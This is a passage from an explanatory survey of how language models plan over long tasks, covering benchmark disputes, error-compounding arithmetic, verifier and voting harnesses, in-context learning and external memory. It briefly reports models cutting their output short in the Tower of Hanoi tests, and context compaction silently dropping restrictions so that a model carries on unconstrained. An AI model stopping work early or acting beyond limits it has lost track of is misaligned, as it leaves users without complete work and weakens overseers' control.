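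On the problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of plan length, as one would expect if it works through the plan step by step. Bohnet and colleagues suspect that failures begin when the reasoning exceeds the generation limit. This can only be part of the explanation, because at that rate a 500-action plan needs about 23,500 tokens, far below the limit that Corrêa and colleagues report for the successor model. The failed attempts tended to be longer than this rate predicts, so the model probably went wrong before it reached the limit.

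The classical planners did much worse on these problems, but they had only 60 seconds for each. The tasks also suit the model unusually well. Each tower contains at most one goal block, so the model can clear the towers one after another, and a short formula gives the length of the shortest plan. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in every tower, so that switching between towers could shorten the plan, Gemini produced valid plans for 18 of 50 problems, most of them about 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary.

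### Newer models, contradictory scores

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025, since updated), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues gave newer models PlanBench problems without an outside planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems and averaged just under 98 per cent across four domains. GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems and averaged 28 per cent across the four.

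GPT-5.4's weights probably don't explain its 33 per cent score, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same developer, averaged 77 per cent. Developers let users set how much a model reasons, and a run with little or no reasoning text would produce this pattern. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because a language model, not a validator, judged the answers. A reader who saw only the 33 per cent score would mistake Mystery Blocksworld for an unsolved problem.

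*PlanningBench* (2026) uses practical tasks instead of PDDL problems and grades each plan against a checklist. GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort, met 90 per cent of the requirements but satisfied all of them in only 58 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 88 per cent of the requirements and all of them in 53 per cent of the tasks. Most of the failed plans were therefore nearly right. Such plans may still be unusable, but producing them is a different weakness from being unable to plan at all.

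### Failing at the parts of planning

Results are less favourable on *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025). Instead of asking for whole plans, it tests eight skills that planning programs use, with questions drawn from 13 planning domains. For example, a model might have to list every action that is possible in a given state, or name a fact that can never become true. With a few exceptions, all the models scored below 65 per cent, and every model did badly on four of the eight skills. Kokel and colleagues conclude that even current frontier models are far from reasoning reliably about planning.

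The paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but the reasoning models whose scores it highlights, o1-preview and o1-mini, date from 2024. o1-preview predicted the effects of an action correctly in 89 per cent of cases and chose a useful next action in 80 per cent, but scored 66 per cent or less on the other skills. Both models are older than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their scores do not contradict what the later models achieved on the competition tasks.

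In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer open models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Their statistical analysis divides the skills into two groups. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments about which actions are possible and what they change, but helped little with questions about what can ever be reached or about landmarks, the facts that must hold at some point in every valid plan.

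Huang and colleagues also gave the models a harness with files for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. Seven of the eight models that could use it did no better than with ordinary written reasoning, so the lack of a place to keep notes does not fully explain the difficulty. However, the largest models in the study have 27 billion weights, and the leading commercial models may do better.

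The low scores also matter less for planning than they seem to. A planner needs to find only one sequence that works, while a question about reachability or landmarks concerns all possible sequences. Someone can travel from Reykjavik to Bucharest without knowing which airports every possible route must pass through. The scoring is also strict, since a model that finds eight of the nine possible actions gets no credit, although a plan needs only one action at a time. Kokel and colleagues have reason to be strict, because they want to know whether a model could serve as a component of a planning program, and such a component would have to return complete lists. A model could therefore do well at planning and badly on these questions, or the reverse.

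### Guarantees, cost and the meaning of the text

Kambhampati and his colleagues acknowledged that o1 was a large improvement but did not take its results as a refutation, objecting that its plans come without any guarantee that they are correct. This is still true of every language model here. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 126. But a classical planner that fails normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan in the same form as a correct one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, submitted a plan of 16 actions for a problem that needs 1,614.

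This is a strong reason to check such plans before carrying them out, but a weaker reason to deny that the models plan, since people often make plans that aren't guaranteed to work.

The objection about cost also holds. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* reports that o1-preview averaged about 40 seconds and 42 cents per Blocksworld problem, none with more than five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the classical planners run on one processor core and often finish in seconds. A language model can in principle save the work of translating a problem into PDDL, but their tests gave it the finished PDDL files. When those files already exist, it makes sense to try a classical planner first.

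Kambhampati's third objection is that readers mistake reasoning text for a record of thought. In 2025 his group trained small transformers on mazes paired with written traces of a search algorithm. When the group replaced the traces with ones from unrelated mazes, the models solved mazes about as often as before, and sometimes more often. So in some models, intermediate text can help even when its content is unrelated to the problem.

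Whether this carries over to large reasoning models is uncertain. Gemini's steady 47 tokens per action suggests that its text is connected to the steps of the plan, but a correlation in length doesn't prove that the model uses the content of that text. Researchers could test this by changing a statement in the middle of the reasoning, such as which block stands on b3, and seeing whether the plan changes to match. The published summaries are even weaker evidence, because they leave out most of the text. VAL's verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning, since it only simulates the actions and checks whether they reach the goal. If the text turned out to be meaningless to a human reader, researchers would know less about how the model found its plan, but the plan would still be valid.

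### Fixed weights and planning

All the models in the competition tests had frozen weights while they worked on the tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, so frozen weights cannot explain GPT-3.5's failure. The models differed in their training and in how much reasoning text they wrote.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a frozen model can plan only in the kinds of problem that its training covered. All eight competition domains were public before Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro, so new tasks with random names do not rule this out, even in the four domains that the model never named. The abstract graphs of Bohnet and colleagues look unfamiliar but follow the same rules as Blocksworld. A stronger test would use a domain invented after the model's training ended, with rules that don't match those of any known domain, and allow the model as much reasoning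 text as it needs.

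## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and how outside checks correct them

Gemini 3 Pro's longest correct block-stacking plan had 619 actions. If each action had carried a 1 per cent risk of ruining the plan, a plan of that length would have succeeded about once in 500 attempts. In March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this kind of arithmetic as a general argument against autoregressive language models, which write token by token.

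Suppose that every new token has the same probability e of leaving the set of texts that can still become a correct answer. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates the argument, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun granted that training can make e smaller. But he argued that it cannot make e zero, and that a real solution would need a model that does not write token by token. He still held this view in September 2025, when he repeated the word "doomed" at a seminar that PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* describes.

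### How fast errors would add up

The formula works for steps of any size. If each step succeeds with probability p and a task allows no mistakes, n steps succeed with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | 80% of runs still correct after | 50% of runs still correct after |
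|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would let a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore see the formula as encouraging for developers.

A checker can have the same effect without any change to the model. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the model try again after each rejection. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, an attempt is wrong and caught with probability 0.009, and wrong and missed with probability 0.001. The model repeats caught attempts, so a step ends up wrong with probability 0.001 / (0.99 + 0.001), or about 0.00101. Half of all runs now go about 687 steps without an uncorrected error, instead of 69. The model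 has to repeat about one attempt every 110 steps, and every attempt has to be checked.

### Whether errors add up that way

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three premises behind the formula: the error probability is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

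Whether or not errors are independent, the probability of a flawless text is (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃) and so on. Each e is the chance of a first error at that position after a flawless start. The product shrinks exponentially if the values of e stay above a fixed level, but it can level off if they fall quickly enough. These values vary a great deal in ordinary text. For example, once a model has written "Reykja", the next token is hardly in doubt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also cites evidence that error rates drop at certain points in a text.

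The third premise is harder to defend for a model that reasons in writing, because such a model can correct a bad move, as in the three-block problem. If a text that corrects itself counts as a correct answer, the text can still turn out right after a bad move, so e is far smaller than the rate of mistakes. If it doesn't count, e does measure the rate of mistakes, but the formula no longer gives the chance of a correct final answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment, states the premise explicitly, assuming that later tokens never bring an output closer to the reference answer. This assumption suits a list of moves that the harness executes as written, but not the reasoning that comes before the list.

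Longer practical tasks give mixed evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, rates tasks by how long they take people and finds the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). METR found that it was only a quarter to a sixth of that length, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict from their results on longer ones.

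Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in 2026 and concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. For example, an agent might have a 50 per cent risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a 5 per cent risk on the others. In the first hour, 27.5 per cent of all runs would fail. By the fourth hour, most runs on the hard tasks would already have failed, and only 11 per cent of the remaining runs would fail, although no single run would have become safer. METR's transcripts are more direct evidence of recovery. Newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

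### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

In a long task, a model normally has to decide on the steps as well as carry them out. Sinha and colleagues built a test in which it only has to carry them out. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number between −99 and 99 for each of many common five-letter words. In every turn the user provides the plan by naming a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18.

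Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights first answered directly, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result, which does not fit the nearly perfect start, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

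Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes of the decline in accuracy, the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length was one cause. This decline almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion weights. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell in all of these models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

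Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because such a run contains no errors for the model to condition on. It does harm only in tasks where the model could otherwise have corrected its first mistake and continued.

Written reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers had all been wrong or all been correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern. A second possible reason is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning. Asking these models to verify their own answers did not fully remove it.

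Reasoning text also lets a model do more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, even very large models could add no more than about six without writing anything first. With reasoning, and with at least 80 per cent accuracy required, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were never corrected, these results would mean that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

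The experiment tested models from 2025 on a task that only resembles a long chain. A sum can be split into parts and added in any order, whereas each move of a plan depends on the moves before it. The experiment does show that a model can fail at a long task even when given the whole plan, so failure on a long task is not by itself evidence about planning.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

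Three months earlier, Apple researchers had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from similar failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

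Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles well, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although most were far below their token limits. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to follow it, they collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

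Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. He raised two objections to the test itself. First, a full list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks. Some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the list too long. Second, part of the River Crossing puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. At most five pairs can therefore cross in a boat for three, but the original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and scored every answer to them as a failure.

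Shojaee and colleagues accepted both corrections in a revised version, dropping Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with more than five pairs. The main result still held, because the models failed long before either limit. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 of 255. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes too early for the token limit to explain it, and suggests that the models ended their output sooner than they had to. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the start.

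Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he notes that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. Both points are fair. The program shows that the models know the method, but a computer carries out the 32,767 moves. So the Tower of Hanoi result mostly concerns execution, as Sinha and colleagues argue.

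Accumulated slips cannot account for the failure on River Crossing. The puzzle with three pairs needs only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. A model that slips about once in a hundred Tower of Hanoi moves should get through 11 moves nine times out of ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing. The models of early 2025 did fail to find a plan for this puzzle, though the later results of Corrêa and colleagues show how quickly such findings become outdated.

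In a further experiment that bears on LeCun's argument, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token, which removes chance from its output. It still collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk problems. Some of the model's mistakes were therefore its most probable tokens, rather than the unlucky draws that a fixed risk per token would suggest.

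### Counting cells in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban so that levels vary in little more than length. Each level is a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal, so the correct answer is one letter repeated the right number of times. The study tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, each with written reasoning, on corridors of 5 to 100 cells in four orientations.

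All three became less accurate once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and in long corridors they almost always failed. Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to miscounting. If a model has a small chance of losing count at each cell, the chance of a correct total falls exponentially with length, as in LeCun's formula. The results fit this pattern only loosely, since GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at around 50 cells. In the longest corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

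In the preprint, Monti and colleagues took the results as a sign of "inherent architectural limitations". In the abstract of the journal version, they dropped that phrase and pointed to accumulating errors and difficulty counting characters and tracking simple states. The milder wording fits the evidence better. A corridor offers no choice of route, so it hardly tests planning, and a limit of 25 moves is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Pro's 619 correct actions on towers of blocks. Monti and colleagues also propose drawing the levels with numbered rows and columns, which would remove the need to count without changing the model's weights.

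### Three ways to get help from outside

A harness can support an unreliable model in several ways, and they differ in who finds the sequence of actions.

| Method | The language model | The outside program | The human designer | Who plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and verify | Proposes complete plans | Checks them and reports errors | Writes the rules for the checker | The model |
| Translate and solve | Describes the start and the goal | Searches for a plan | Writes the possible actions | The solver |
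| Vote on tiny steps | Applies a given rule once | Counts votes and passes on the state | Supplies the rule and the steps | The designer |

### Generate and verify

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the first method in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). It runs as a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the problem.
2. The model writes a complete candidate plan.
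3. A verifier simulates the plan against formal rules.
4. If the plan fails, the harness adds the verifier's error message to the context and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

In the three-block problem, where C starts on A, a model might propose putting B on C and then A on B. The verifier reports that the second move is impossible because A has blocks on top of it. This feedback steers the model towards moving C off A first.

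The verifier never suggests a move, so the model does the planning, despite the paper's title. The verifier guarantees that every accepted plan is valid under the rules, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ever produce a valid plan. A person who rejects plans until one looks right does the same job less visibly, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that some reported planning successes depend on such help.

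Monti and colleagues cite results for o1-preview on ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The model solved 10 to 12 per cent alone and about 43 per cent inside an LLM-Modulo loop, at a much higher cost. Repetition may explain much of the gain, because a model with an 11 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each of five independent attempts would succeed at least once in 44 per cent of cases, even without error messages.

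Checking only whole plans also requires many more attempts as plans grow. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 690-step plan is flawless about once in a thousand attempts. With a check after every step, only about seven steps would need repeating. But such a check can usually detect only illegal moves. Putting B on C is legal but still a mistake, as is pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. To catch those errors, the checker would have to look ahead, and so do some of the planning itself.

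### Translate and solve

In the second method the model writes no plan at all. Monti and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. A person writes and tests a PDDL file with the possible actions of Sokoban.
2. The model reads the map and writes a second file with the cells, the starting positions and the goal.
3. A parser checks that file and returns any errors to the model.
4. A classical planner, such as Fast Downward, searches for a plan.
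5. The harness passes the result back to the model, which may try again after a failure, up to three times in all.

Here the model translates the map into a problem file, and the solver does the planning. The solver's guarantee applies only to the problem in the file, which may not match the map. If the model records a 30-cell corridor as 28 cells long, the solver returns a correct plan for the shorter corridor, and the box stops two cells short of the goal.

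Only GPT-5-mini could use the tools reliably. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote incoherent files or kept calling the tools without stopping. The solver modestly slowed the decline in GPT-5-mini's accuracy as corridors got longer. The model's files contained syntax errors in only seven of 320 runs. Most failures came from well-formed files that described the wrong corridor, especially when the corridor was vertical. The solver handled a part of the task that was trivial in a corridor and left the model to do the counting, which was the hard part. Dividing the work this way could help much more on a puzzle with many boxes and possible dead ends.

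### Vote on tiny steps

The third method produced the longest error-free run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without trained reasoning. For each move, their harness does the following:

1. It starts a new call to the model that contains only the rules, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
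2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The harness discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects further replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It puts the winning position into the call for the next move.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, then the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

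1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For an error rate of one in a thousand, which is about what the model achieved in its shorter replies, the formula gives these chances of completing the whole run:

| Required lead | Errors per step | Chance of a million flawless steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. But when one call covers many moves, two replies rarely agree on all of them, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on answers that each covered many steps.

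Voting requires that repeated replies to the same step don't share the same mistake. Errors at different steps may be related, although LeCun's argument assumes they are independent. In two runs of a 10,000-step trial, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 rounds of votes. In two of the wrong replies to that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. If most replies had made that mistake, voting would have confirmed it. Discarding long and badly formatted replies helped because they were more likely to be wrong, often in the same way.

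The model did none of the planning. Every call included a rule that solves the puzzle: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues concede that a few lines of ordinary code could apply this rule without error. They chose the task to study execution alone, and they mention that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. Their run does not contradict LeCun's formula for a single unchecked chain, since GPT-4.1-mini has the weakness he described. But the harness made up for that weakness, so the run refutes the inference from the formula to the claim that token-by-token models cannot carry out very long tasks.

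*LEAD* (2026) tests isolated calls on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle with sliding and jumping checkers. It explains that isolation stops earlier mistakes from influencing later replies. But a call given only the current position has no record to show that the position is already wrong, so an error has to be caught at the step where it occurs.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model has to find the steps itself. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and others vote on the proposals, repeating until the parts are small enough to solve directly. GPT-4.1-mini reached a perfect score on multiplying two five-digit numbers with enough votes, and 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. The model does plan here on a small scale, although schoolbooks have long taught good ways to split up a multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether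 all important problems can be divided in this way, and whether a model could find a division that nobody has written down.

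## Learning held in text: the context window and external memory

None of the runs described so far made the model better at the next run. With the weights W fixed, any such improvement has to come through c, the text in the context, either within one session or from notes that a harness saves for later sessions.

### How a frozen network learns from examples

In-context learning relies on attention, the operation through which each layer of a transformer combines information from different tokens. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, counting a value more heavily the better its key matches the query. The network's weights fix how the layer computes these lists from the text, so the same weights can pass on quite different information in sessions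 with different text.

Copying is the simplest case. Suppose a letter mentions a Mrs Tolliver, and later the model has just written "Mrs" again. An early layer has tagged every token with the one before it, so "Tolliver" carries the tag "Mrs". A later layer finds the token with that tag and makes "Tolliver" a likely next word. Researchers at Anthropic named this mechanism an induction head. It also works for names that never occurred in training, because it copies whatever followed the same word earlier in the text.

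Attention can also combine examples into a rule. Two papers from 2022 studied this in simplified models: *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. Both groups gave small transformers pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule, then had them predict the output for a new input.

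Suppose the baker never states her rule but gives two examples: one dozen is 13 rolls, and two dozen are 26. She then asks about four dozen. An ordinary learning program could fit the line y = m × x. It would start with m = 0 and change m in small steps to reduce the squared error, which is gradient descent. With a step size s, the first step gives

m = s × (1 × 13 + 2 × 26) = s × 65

If s is 0.2, then m is 13 and the answer for four dozen is 4 × 13 = 52. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, a simplified form in which the layer multiplies the query by each key and uses the product directly. Here the query is 4, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 13 and 26:

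0.2 × [(4 × 1) × 13 + (4 × 2) × 26] = 0.2 × (52 + 208) = 52

The two calculations always agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. The step size of 0.2 happens to suit these examples perfectly. With 0.1, one layer would give 26, two layers 39 and three layers 45.5, the same results as one, two and three steps of gradient descent.

The network's weights contain only the procedure, not the number 13, so they would work equally well if the baker's dozen were 12. When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers, the layers learned to do nearly the same calculation as this construction. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained transformers' predictions closely matched those of standard methods for fitting lines, and that the best-matching method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data.

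Large language models use a more complicated form of attention and are trained on ordinary text, so it is uncertain whether they do anything like gradient descent when they read examples. The result still shows that a network with fixed weights can contain a learning procedure, at least for simple rules.

When the session ends, the harness discards the text, along with any keys and values it had stored to save time. If the next session contains no examples, the sum above has no terms, and the model has no points to fit a line to, though it still can fit one when given examples.

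### What happens as the context fills

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the context doubles this work for each token the model writes. It also doubles the memory needed to store the keys and values.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, could take in about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold per year. The longest windows can hardly have grown that fast, because Transformer still gave one to two million tokens as the upper end in early 2026. Much of the growth probably came from other models catching up.

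A model may also accept more text than it can use well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that the models of the time used facts at the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than facts in the middle. Newer models do better. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, length alone did little harm to the largest models, and Epoch AI reports that leading models are getting much better at using long contexts.

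Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has given one possible reason for the remaining decline. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* quotes him as explaining that a developer may train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. In that case the weakness lies in the training, and longer training texts should reduce it, but they would also make training slower and more expensive. Epoch AI warns that longer reinforcement-learning runs lengthen each research cycle, and that very long contexts will need better hardware and algorithms to be affordable.

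### Summarising old context

Harnesses for long tasks usually use compaction to avoid filling the context window. When the text approaches a set limit, the harness prompts the model for a summary and replaces the older text with it.

The writer of a summary has to guess what will matter later. If the baker's chat grows too long, the model might condense it to "customer ordered 52 rolls for 26 euros". This summary is correct but omits the rule about her dozen, so the next order will come out wrong. Dwarkesh Patel writes in an essay for his AI interview podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

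*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts in a model's context. It also dropped restrictions on the model's behaviour without warning. A dropped restriction is harder to notice than a missing fact, because the model carries on as though nobody had set one.

Losses compound over repeated summaries, much as errors do over the steps of a plan. If each round kept 90 per cent of the facts, only 35 per cent would remain after ten rounds. A harness can avoid this by saving the full text elsewhere for the model to search, but the model then retrieves a fact only if it searches for the right thing.

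### Is a long enough context sufficient?

Patel's June 2025 essay began a public dispute over whether such methods could ever replace learning on the job. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and complained mainly that they did not improve with practice as his human editors had. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes better instructions for the next one, but no pupil would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

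Another of his observations is more favourable to the models. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad. It began to make good suggestions after he showed it a paragraph he had rewritten, but it had lost this improvement by the end of the session. As with the baker's rule, a harness could paste his rewritten paragraphs into the next session. The model would then have the examples themselves, unlike the saxophone pupils, who had only instructions. However, after months of work the examples would no longer fit in the context window, and something would have to select or condense them.

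Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a little more training would probably solve the podcast problem, but that no provider offers this as an easy feature. On his view, this limit lies in the deployment. Patel doubted that a solution would come quickly, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

According to the news site Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that continual learning was a major bottleneck. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the difference fundamental. If he is right, giving a model more room for notes would only partly solve the problem, because its notes would contain whatever narrow lessons it drew from experience.

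Amodei had been more optimistic that August, saying Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In these quotations, neither man specifies whether the solution would be in the weights or in text. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the field needs no special solution, because larger systems will eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning.

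By June 2026, Patel had taken up the best argument for long contexts. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context. If the employee reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, six months come to about seven million tokens, three to eight times the largest windows that the news site reported. That is a large gap, but context windows have already grown by a larger factor since 2020, when GPT-3 could take in only about two thousand tokens.

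In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel objects that a store that grows with every user and task cannot scale. He argues that people compress what they experience and that this helps them generalise. He also points out that even a model that learned very well in context would lose everything it had learned unless the lessons got back into the weights. He reads Amodei's remark about training lengths as a hint that training on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he concedes he may be reading too much into it.

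His objection is strong against keeping every token but weaker against text in general, because a page of rules drawn from a thousand conversations is also compressed, and a harness can save it when the session ends. A reply to the essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* adds that a model need not do all its learning within one forward pass, since it can write itself notes, such as where to look first for a certain kind of bug. Skills like playing the saxophone remain a problem for this approach, because a note can contain only what someone can put into words.

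With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks doubtful unless notes count as a satisfying solution. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of the year, still describes continual learning as text files that a harness inserts into the context. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September conversation, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra still treats the problem as open. When asked what technical reason might explain a 2036 without superintelligence, he gave the default answer that models had failed to generalise and nobody had solved continual learning, though he thought this outcome unlikely.

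Patel (2025) predicted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers would probably release a product they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away.

### Write, store, retrieve, insert

Most current work tries to manage the context better instead of changing the weights, as Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, also observe. External memory extends this beyond a single session. The harness runs a loop of four steps:

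1. **Write.** After a task, the model or the harness records something useful, such as "In this shop, a dozen means thirteen".
2. **Store.** The harness saves the note in a file or database, often with a title and a description of when it applies.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new task arrives, a search program looks for relevant notes.
4. **Insert.** The harness adds the notes it has found to the context, and the model answers.

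Some search programs compare words. BM25, a widely used method, ranks a document higher if it shares many words with the query, especially rare ones. Other programs compare numerical representations of meaning, so a search for "bread rolls" might also find a note on buns.

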